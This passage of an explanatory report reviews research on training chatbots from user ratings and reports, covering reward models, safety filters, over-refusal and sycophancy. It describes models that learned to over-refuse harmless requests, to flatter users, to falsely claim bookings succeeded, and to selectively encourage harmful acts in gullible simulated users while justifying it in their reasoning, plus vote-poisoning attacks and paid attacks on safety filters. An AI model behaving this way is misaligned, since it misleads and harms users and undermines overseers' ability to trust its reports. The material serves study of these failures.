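2. Trained raters relabel a sample, following written instructions. They also read messages that nobody reported. Meta's raters supplied 22,928 labels, compared with 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users.
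3. The developer trains a classifier on the labels, either a reward model or a safety filter. It can then label millions of messages that no person has judged.
4. The developer retrains the chatbot to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Meta used a method called Cringe loss, which works through a bad message roughly word by word and makes a plausible alternative more likely than the word the model had chosen.
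5. Staff test the new model for both harm and over-refusal. A chatbot that changed the subject at every awkward moment would do very well on a test for harm alone.

The classifier is important because users react to few messages, about 4% in BlenderBot's case. Xu and colleagues measured a chatbot's quality by the share of its replies that their main reward model predicted people would call good. When they trained a small version of BlenderBot directly on users' clicks, this share rose only from 83.3% to 85.1%. When they first trained the classifier, a separate reward model, on users' clicks and used it to label the bot's other messages as well, the share reached 89.5%.

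In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) paid people to talk to chatbots that could search the internet and to give feedback on every reply. Feedback that identified which part of the system had failed, such as a poor search query, improved the chatbots more than a good-or-bad rating or a written comment. The study measured quality rather than safety, but its result is a good reason to ask users whether a filter or the model itself failed.

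### How well reward models predict what raters think

Meta trained several reward models on different data to find out how useful users' reactions were. It compared the models' predictions with the judgements of paid raters and tested whether the models could distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones.

| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw user reactions | 80.7% | 79.4% |
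| User reactions, after removing unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid raters' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid raters' labels and the cleaned user reactions | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Paid raters' labels, user reactions and public safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Users supplied about four times as many labels as the paid raters, but the raters' labels produced a much better reward model. Adding the cleaned user reactions to the raters' labels improved general accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and reduced safety accuracy by 2.8 points. The general accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the test used only messages on which all three raters agreed, which excluded the hardest cases.

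The safety figures need even more caution. The test came from an older collection in which about one text in ten is unsafe. If the test had the same mix, a classifier that labelled every text safe would have been 90% accurate, about the same as the reward model trained on paid raters' labels. Only training on the public safety datasets, built to teach classifiers to recognise offensive language, raised accuracy much. But the test came from one of those datasets, so the resulting reward model's 98.2% accuracy probably overstates how well it would do on new kinds of text.

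### Removing unreliable reporters

Removing unreliable users raised the reward model's accuracy by only 1.3 points. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had reported a much larger gain in an earlier experiment with simulated users. The researchers built a benchmark called SafetyMix from texts that paid workers had already labelled safe or unsafe. They assigned about ten texts to each simulated user and made half of the users mislabel 80% of their texts. A classifier trained on 200 of the resulting labels had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest. The test weighted safe and unsafe texts equally, so guessing would have produced an error rate of 50%.

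To find the false labels, the researchers trained classifiers on part of the data and treated a user's label in the rest as suspicious if it disagreed with the classifiers' prediction. Deleting only the suspicious labels cut the error rate to 19%. Deleting everything from users with too many suspicious labels cut it only to 23%, because these users had labelled some texts correctly. The best method deleted everything from the users with the most suspicious labels and only the suspicious labels from everyone else. It cut the error rate to 12%, close to the 8% that the researchers achieved by removing exactly the false labels.

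The best method removed 83% of the bad examples, but nearly half of the examples it removed were good. When all the users were honest, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. With real reports, it could discard correct but unusual ones, such as a report of a slur that hardly anyone else recognises.

In another version of the experiment, the bad actors supplied only unsafe text, worded to be hard to recognise, and marked all of it safe. The error rate was 21% without filtering. Five of the six filtering methods raised it to between 28% and 38%, and the sixth left it unchanged. Ju and colleagues suggest that the methods failed partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such text. Real users who praise a chatbot for a harmful answer also mark unsafe text as safe, though they don't mean to mislead anyone.

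*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposed having several users rate each text and using a statistical model to infer each user's habits from the pattern of agreement. A user who almost always gives the wrong answer is then nearly as useful as one who gives the right answer, because the developer can reverse the labels. In simulations with 50 users, the method recovered the correct labels very accurately even when 90% of users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent. It did badly when most users answered at random.

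The method must assume that most texts are safe, because the pattern of agreement alone can't show which group of users is honest. It would also be awkward to use with a chatbot, because normally only one person sees each answer. The developer would have to show people's conversations to other users, or pay raters and lose much of the saving.

### Retraining the safety filter

Xu and colleagues also retrained BlenderBot's safety filter on labelled messages from the public website. They measured the result with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocked messages that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe messages that the filter blocks).

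F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 unsafe messages and also blocks 20 harmless ones. Its precision is 75% (60 of the 80 blocked messages were unsafe) and its recall is 60%, so its F1 score is about 67 out of 100. The score is low if either measure is low, so a filter that blocks everything scores badly when unsafe messages are rare.

On data from the website, the filter's F1 score rose from 51.4 to 98.4. This comparison is unfair to the old filter, which was running on the website when Meta collected the data, so any unsafe bot message that reached a user was one it had missed. The new filter had also trained on messages of the same kind. The result is decent evidence that retraining can repair known failures, but not that the new filter was almost perfect.

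Meta also tested both filters on four older datasets. The scores hardly changed on three of them, but on the fourth, for which researchers asked people to write deliberately difficult examples, the F1 score fell from 86.2 to 78.7. The paper describes safety on the standard public datasets as unaffected, which seems too generous. A filter has to withstand people who try to get past it, and the new one appears worse at this, though much better at handling the failures found on the website.

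### Better ratings without better safety

A filter can stop an unsafe reply, but it would be better if the chatbot didn't write one. To test whether users' ratings could achieve this, Xu and colleagues trained a version of BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Most of the ratings were predictions from the main reward model, which had labelled each of the bot's past messages thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

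They then tested the chatbot without its filter in conversations at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the results for the easiest conversations, where the old filter had flagged nothing, and the hardest, where it had flagged at least 5% of the messages. The last four versions add something to the training on predicted ratings.

| Training | Quality score | Safe replies, easiest conversations | Safe replies, hardest conversations |
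|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Predicted thumbs ratings | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Ratings, with unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Ratings, with one fixed safe reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Ratings, with varied safe replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Ratings, with varied safe replies and counter-examples | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

Training on the predicted ratings made the chatbot's replies better in general, but there is no sign that it made them safer, even though the reward model had trained on safety datasets as well as on ratings. Safety in the hardest conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%, though this could be chance. All the safety scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that Meta tested 500 replies at each level, and a gap of this size is not unusual in samples that small.

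Xu and colleagues offer two explanations: the reward model took account of many things besides safety, and some of the messages it labelled thumbs-up may have been unsafe. The first explanation fits the ratings well. Raters judged 16.9% of the bot's messages bad but only 1.1% inappropriate, so roughly one bad message in fifteen was inappropriate. A reward model that ignored safety could still predict most ratings, and a chatbot could get much better ratings just by staying on topic and making sense.

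### Teaching a chatbot when to be cautious

Meta next tried training the chatbot on its unsafe replies as examples of what not to say. This hardly changed its safety, and the quality score fell to 71.3% because the chatbot often became incoherent. The researchers thought it had learned what to avoid without learning what to say instead.

They then trained the chatbot to give a safe reply: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" Safety in the hardest conversations rose to 99.4%, but the quality score fell to 39.7% because the chatbot also used the reply in harmless conversations, which users would probably have found unbearable.

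Varying the reply solved most of this problem. Meta wrote several templates and inserted a name or subject from the user's last message, so that the chatbot would connect its caution with particular topics. This brought the quality score back up to 87.7%. Meta also added counter-examples, which were harmless conversations where changing the subject was the wrong response. The quality score then returned to 90.4%, and safety in the hardest conversations was 99.6%. A developer could collect counter-examples from reports of over-refusal, although Meta used software to pick the conversations.

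The safety figures have a serious weakness because Meta's retrained filter both selected the unsafe examples for training and classified the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. A score of 99.6% therefore means that the chatbot hardly ever wrote anything this filter would block. If the filter missed some kinds of unsafe reply, such as polite encouragement of self-harm, the chatbot could produce such replies and still score 99.6%. The quality score is similarly circular because the reward model that produced the training labels also scored the results.

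Meta trained the full-size BlenderBot 3x, which had 175 billion parameters, in three rounds, using the reward model and the new safety filter to label messages. It also threw out thumbs-up examples from users who had produced unsafe messages in their conversations. Paid raters called 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original model, and 0.4% inappropriate, compared with 1.3%. The first round had raised the share of good replies to 88.7% but left the share of inappropriate ones at 1.3%.

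These are good results, but the raters saw only replies to conversations that Meta considered safe, and the percentages for inappropriate replies probably represent fewer than ten replies for each model. On the public website, users flagged 0.07% of the new model's messages as inappropriate and 0.15% of the old model's. These figures also come from few flags. Both models had the new filter by then, so this comparison does not measure any improvement from the filter.

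### Looking for failures that nobody reported

OpenAI took a different approach to finding training data for the filter it offered to developers in 2022. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described how the company chose texts for labelling from its own traffic. Its current filter first scored a large random sample, with personal information masked. Staff then selected texts in three ways:

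- at random, so that part of the data still resembled ordinary use
- from those with high scores, which were likely to be harmful
- from those with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain.

In an experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen by this combined method were undesirable, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. The relative difference was greatest for rare material. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the selected texts and 0.03% of the random ones, so raters had to read about 150 texts to find one threat instead of more than 3,000.

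Labelled texts from real traffic were also much more useful than public datasets. Markov and colleagues scored filters from 0 to 1 on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all possible thresholds. A filter trained only on public and artificial examples scored 0.086 at detecting self-harm. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised the score to 0.621.

However, two of the three selection methods depend on the filter's own scores. If the filter is confident that a dangerous text is harmless, only the random sample is likely to include it. A user report can alert staff to such a text directly, which is a strong argument for using reports alongside these methods. OpenAI's paper did not test the combination.

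OpenAI also handled suspicious labels more carefully than SafetyMix, which deletes the texts automatically. Staff split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the other half. They flagged texts where the prediction disagreed with the label, and auditors reviewed a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, raters relabelled all the flagged texts. This takes more work than deleting the texts, but it can preserve unusual labels that are correct.

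An early version of OpenAI's filter classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct false positives like this one, OpenAI wrote insulting sentence templates and filled them sometimes with groups of people and sometimes with objects, such as a black blanket, so the filter could learn that insulting an object isn't hate speech. After OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples, the filter's score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The company acknowledged that some bias remained.

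### Learning from real conversations since 2025

Meta later ran a much larger experiment with user feedback, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart, so the researchers made hearts more common in their training set of a million examples. They then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get one.

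This reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. The researchers tried to remove the misleading examples with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. They kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward model trained on experts' judgements of harmful answers. A third reward model scored helpfulness.

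They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same weight on safety and helpfulness but zero, moderate or high weight on hearts. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the one trained without them, and the high version received 28% more. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both. They write in the introduction that the training maintained safety, which is hard to reconcile with the lower scores.

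The experiment used a larger model and a different kind of feedback, and it supports the main lesson from BlenderBot that answers people like more are not necessarily safer. It doesn't show how much the safety reward helped, because Han and colleagues did not train a version without it. Without that reward, safety might have fallen much further.

*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on the follow-up messages people write during conversations, taken from the WildChat logs. Its researchers noticed that users sometimes complain after a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, and they regard these complaints as noise. That is sensible when the refusal was correct, but people complain about over-refusal in the same way, so someone still has to decide which refusals were justified. A developer that discarded every complaint about a refusal would lose its evidence of false positives.

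*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on users' conversations and natural comments, but its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, and it leaves safer reward models to future work. It also proposes that a deployed model should keep learning from its users, and predicts major gains. That would be riskier than training on a fixed set, because each new version would influence the feedback used to train the next. Ju and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody knew whether errors in such a cycle would accumulate or correct themselves.

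### Using harmless requests to reduce over-refusal

When a user reports a wrongful refusal, the developer gets an example of a harmless request that looks harmful. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models confuse such requests with dangerous ones. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also refused more harmless look-alikes, rejecting more than 20% of these by the end of training.

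The researchers traced this to the way training on one request affects a model's response to another. In one of their examples, a question about eliminating jobs at a company resembles a question about "terminating people I don't like". If the two requests affect the same parameters in similar ways, teaching the model to refuse the dangerous one also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one.

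One way to reduce unnecessary refusals is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of harmless requests that it answered on one benchmark from 34% to 53%, with no loss of measured safety. For Llama-3-8B, the share stayed at 59%. Lu and colleagues got better results by training the models to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones before teaching them to refuse. The share rose to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and 85% for Llama-3-8B, while measured safety fell by one or two percentage points. Llama-3-8B also became worse at some general knowledge questions, dropping from 56% to 51% on one science test.

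These results suggest that reports of over-refusal could be useful, but adding them to the training data may not be enough. The experiment measured over-refusal by looking for typical phrases such as "I cannot", so a vague, useless answer that avoided these phrases would have counted as a success.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looks for "refusal triggers", the parts of harmful training examples that lead models to refuse. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal an attack but are also ordinary in database work. Training on harmless examples chosen to match these triggers reduced over-refusal much more than training on general harmless text. In one test with the general text, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 67%. Developers could use user reports to find out which triggers cause problems in practice, though the paper doesn't test this.

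*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changes the answers the model learns from. When a model refuses, it typically says that it won't help and explains why. The researchers found that the statement that it won't help was a cause of over-refusal. Training only on the explanations reduced wrongful refusals and rarely compromised safety.

All three methods change the model's own refusals, so they would not reduce wrongful blocks by a separate safety filter.

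### What remains untested on current models

The finding that general ratings don't repair safety probably applies to current models, because its likely causes have little to do with model size. Unsafe answers are still rare compared with dull or mistaken ones, and people still dislike refusals. Counter-examples also seem likely to help current models, since they helped OpenAI's filter in 2022, BlenderBot in 2023 and the newer models that Lu and colleagues tested.

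SafetyMix's error rates are much less likely to apply. Its classifier had only 128 million parameters and was trained on 200 examples, so a few dozen false labels could make it much less accurate. A developer today could have a strong language model check each report before using it. The model might catch many false reports, but it could also reject correct reports of failures it doesn't recognise.

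None of these experiments compares a current safety filter retrained with user reports against the same filter retrained without them. Anthropic's account of narrowing the Fable 5 biology filter doesn't isolate the effect of reports either. A fair comparison would give both versions the same amount of new training data and test them on harmful and harmless requests that neither had seen.

Judging the reports has also become harder. A paid worker could usually tell in seconds whether BlenderBot had been rude. But a rater may need specialist knowledge and access to hours of earlier work to decide whether a filter was right to interrupt a virologist or a long programming session. Meta's method depended on about 23,000 labels from ordinary crowdworkers, and getting that many from virologists would cost far more.

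## Experiments on feedback that makes a model worse

When Meta trained BlenderBot on predicted ratings, its answers improved but were no safer. Training on users' approval can also make a model worse.

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. The chatbot could point out the flaw or flatter the user. The developer scores each answer with a main reward signal for quality and a second signal for user approval. The scores in this example are invented.

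| Answer | Main signal | User approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight w exceeds about 0.29. The candid answer leads by 0.72 to 0.66 when w is 0.2, but trails by 0.68 to 0.69 when w is 0.3. Over many rounds of training, even a lead this small can change what the model usually writes.

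The threshold also depends on how well the main signal distinguishes the two answers. If it gave the flattering answer 0.78 instead of 0.6, that answer would score higher overall at any weight above about 0.04. A main signal can easily mark down a wrong sum, but it has no correct answer to check against when the subject is a quarrel with a sister. A weight that does no damage in mathematics could therefore produce flattery in personal conversations. OpenAI's early explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, that several changes had together weakened the main signal, is consistent with this calculation.

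In its experiment with heart emojis, Meta tested different weights on real users. Han and colleagues found that the model's helpfulness score fell by 4% with a moderate weight on hearts and by 16% with a high one. The model also learned to say goodbye, because people often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the high weight, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

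Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, the main signal. In the invented example, requiring a helpfulness score of at least 0.7 would stop the flattering answer from getting any reward for its hearts. But this fails if flattering answers already score highly on helpfulness.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for more serious harm. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on reward signals. The rewards came from other language models, which played users and rated the answers. Most of the experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers retrained it on the answers with especially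 good or bad ratings.

There were four settings:

- **Therapy-style conversations.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to answers that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.
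- **Advice about a first harmful act, such as smoking.** Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Political questions.** The model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

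At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Users whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot still rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, while independent users did not. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

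The model could earn the most reward by treating the two groups of users differently. It kept its good ratings from the 98% and gained better ones from the 2%, as long as the conversation contained some clue to which group the user belonged to.

### Remedies that only partly worked

The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the mix. It did improve the models' scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

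The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected answers as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from claiming false success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the model could still become harmful after training only on borderline conversations that the filter had accepted.

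### Why average ratings and spot checks miss it

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations involve users who are open to manipulation, and the model behaves badly only with them. The average rating goes up, because these users give better ratings and everyone else's stay the same. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the reviewer does see one, it may look like an isolated mistake.

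Standard benchmarks can miss the problem completely, because their questions may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. The model trained on feedback from users, 2% of whom were open to manipulation, scored the same on tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, and more questions of the same kind would not have helped.

Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user.

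The researchers recommend examining suspicious answers to the kinds of conversation used in training. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have those conversations. Automated judges recognised the harm in the therapy and political settings, where it was obvious, but could miss it in the other two.

### What simulated users can establish

The weakest part of this study is the simulated users, though testing on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that led the simulated users to reward harm. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence of what a model can learn if some people reward harmful answers, but not of how many people do.

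Simulated users can also differ from real ones in ways that are easy to overlook. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that training a simulator to match the content of real users' messages did not necessarily make its messages harder to tell from real ones. Researchers still use simulated users, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites growing evidence that they are useful for training.

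Data from real Claude users support the assumption that some people reward harmful answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to look for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. In the worst examples, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

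The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for harm. This is worrying because developers use such reward models to stop chatbots from simply pleasing people.

These findings concern potential harm, because the researchers could rarely see what happened after a conversation, though some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. The users who gave feedback may also differ from those who didn't, and the study doesn't show that Claude learned to single out vulnerable people. So far, the evidence that some real users reward harmful answers is much stronger than the evidence that any public chatbot has learned to target those users.

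### Whether people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people thought they were in the wrong, and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had reported two of the three experiments, with 1,604 people, in a 2025 preprint.

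In the two experiments reported in 2025, participants rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the same source with similar questions. But discussing a real conflict with the endorsing chatbot made participants 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many participants called flattering models "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether an answer was balanced may not reveal the flattery.

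The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral answer, so the results may reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. In that study, 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not because they thought its advice was better.

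In another of their experiments, 1,364 people either talked to one of these chatbots for three weeks or used none. Those with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but at the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Thumbs-up ratings after each conversation would not have shown this difference.

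Nearly half the participants in the choice experiment preferred one of the other chatbots, so not everybody wants flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised even though it was sycophantic on average, so flattery does not always push people further towards their existing views. A developer would therefore need to measure how a chatbot affects users' decisions as well as how much it agrees with them.

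### How preference training amplifies agreement

A slight preference for agreement among raters can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They consider a user who states a false belief, and a model that may agree or correct it. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

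new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β is how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards, and the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time and the gap is 0.5. Training raises agreement to 54% if β is 2 and to 76% if β is 4. If the gap is −0.5, because correcting earns the higher reward, a β of 2 reduces agreement to 14%. The same training can therefore make a model more honest or more flattering, depending on the sign of the gap.

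When answers have many different rewards, the gap in average reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them does not always show whether training will increase agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement increases exactly when, across the original model's answers, it is positively correlated with e^(βr), where r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of training. Under strong training, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can therefore increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average reward.

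To see how often rewards favour agreement in practice, the researchers took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer became more likely to agree with the user's mistake on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less likely to do so on the rest.

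This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but the test covered factual questions, where a reward model is most likely to distinguish true answers from false ones. It might score agreement above truth more often in personal advice.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that match it. This possibility is important for user reports because the person who clicks thumbs-up in a chat app is nearly always the person who asked the question.

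The proposed remedy lowers the reward for an answer that agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires software that reliably detects the agreement, and a model could learn to flatter in ways the software misses.

Better raters would not solve the whole problem, because a reward model can introduce biases of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models for five biases, including preferences for flattery, length and vagueness. The models' preferences conflicted with those of most human raters in 39.4% of comparisons. Retraining on examples designed to correct the biases reduced the mismatch by only 6.9%.

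### Votes cast in bad faith

Some users may deliberately damage a model with the rating buttons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user's votes could change a model for everyone, for example by making it state falsehoods or write insecure code. The model's general abilities stayed about the same, so a routine quality test might not reveal the change.

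The experiments used small models trained directly on the votes. A company that checks feedback before training on it should be harder to attack. Hillel and colleagues call for stronger auditing and more caution about training on unfiltered feedback. A developer could, for example, limit how much any one account can influence training and look for unusual clusters of votes on the same subject. It could also check highly rated answers before using them, and test each new model for false claims and insecure code before release.

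These precautions have drawbacks. A limit per account does little against someone with many accounts. Filters for suspicious votes also discard good ones, as they did in the SafetyMix experiments, so someone still has to check the unusual reports.

### Using ratings to find faults

There is a good case for developers to stop training on ratings but keep using them to find faults. A model can't learn how to win good ratings if they don't affect its training. Ratings can also be informative about what they measure. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's scores and the rate at which real users sent hearts. They recommend using these scores to decide which versions to release, but only alongside separate checks of safety, helpfulness and accuracy.

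Asking a more specific question also helps. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be very sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than those designed not to be, a very large difference for a study of this kind. People can apparently recognise flattery when a questionnaire asks about it, even though many prefer a flattering chatbot. A button labelled "agreed with me too easily" might therefore be more useful than a thumbs-down, although the flattery in this study was probably more blatant than most.

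Ratings left out of training still influence a model if the developer creates many versions and releases the one users like best, because this selects for approval. OpenAI selected the GPT-4o update this way, in addition to training on clicks. Selection pushes the model in the same direction as direct training, but the effect should be weaker because there are far fewer versions to choose from.

Fixing only the faults that users report has a similar effect. If users complained about false booking confirmations, staff would train the model to stop giving them. But the model would continue to talk people out of their trips if nobody complained about it, and that behaviour could spread, as it did when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data.

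Ratings are safest when staff use them to decide which conversations to read, but judge the answers by some other standard. The conversations they read should include highly rated ones, especially those about relationships, health and strong personal beliefs.

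## Structured testing as a check on user reports

Many faults produce neither bad ratings nor complaints. A developer can look for these by having people review random samples of traffic, testing the model on a fixed set of questions, or paying experts to attack it.

| Method | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Harmful answers wrongly let through | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Finds many, gives no rate | Finds few, gives no rate | Harm that users enjoy or don't recognise |
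| Random samples | Gives a rate | Gives a rate, but needs very large samples | Harm spread over several conversations |
| Fixed tests | Finds the kinds in the test | Finds the kinds in the test | New kinds of failure |
| Expert attacks | Not usually the aim | Finds failures that take skill to cause | Harm that involves no attacker |

### Random samples of traffic

A filter can err by blocking harmless requests or by letting harmful ones through. The logs show only how many requests were blocked and how many weren't, but a developer can estimate how often each error occurs by having reviewers read a random sample from each group. User reports can't provide these estimates because they leave out everyone who didn't report a problem. Fixed tests and expert attacks can't either, because their mix of requests differs from that of real traffic.

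The invented filter blocks 20,970 of 1,000,000 requests, and 1,000 of the million are harmful. Reviewers who read 1,000 of the blocked requests will find about 953 harmless ones. The developer can conclude that the filter wrongly blocked roughly 20,000 requests, or 2% of all the harmless ones.

Missed harm is much harder to measure. This filter let through 979,030 requests, ten of them harmful, so reviewers who read 10,000 of them would have a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 3 in 10,000 were harmful. But that rate would still mean 294 missed requests, compared with the 990 that the filter caught. The developer would know only that the filter misses somewhere between almost none and 23% of harmful requests, a range too wide to be much use if the subject is weapons.

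Staff can narrow the range by reading more of the requests that the filter nearly blocked, where misses are more likely, and weighting the results. If they read one in ten of those requests, each miss they find counts as ten. They still have to read some requests that the filter passed by a wide margin, where a single miss may count as thousands.

Reviewers also need rules for what counts as an error. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity filter should do. The filter should block clearly malicious work such as ransomware. For now it should also block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. It should allow debugging and log analysis, so a block on either is probably a false positive. Other tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, fall in between. Anthropic expects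 many of these requests to get through but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, so a reviewer can't always tell a mistake from a deliberate block.

### What Anthropic's published rates measure

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early filter blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The researchers then built a more selective filter for chemical weapons and tried it on 5,000 random conversations. It raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic says was not statistically significant.

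Users' experiences can differ greatly from that average. The filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A working chemist might therefore find the filter maddening even though most people would hardly notice it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems. The researchers measured the share of real queries each system blocked and paid attackers to look for serious weaknesses in it. They counted a weakness as serious if an attack using it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

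| System | Queries blocked | Attempts by attackers | Serious weaknesses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two such filters in sequence | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

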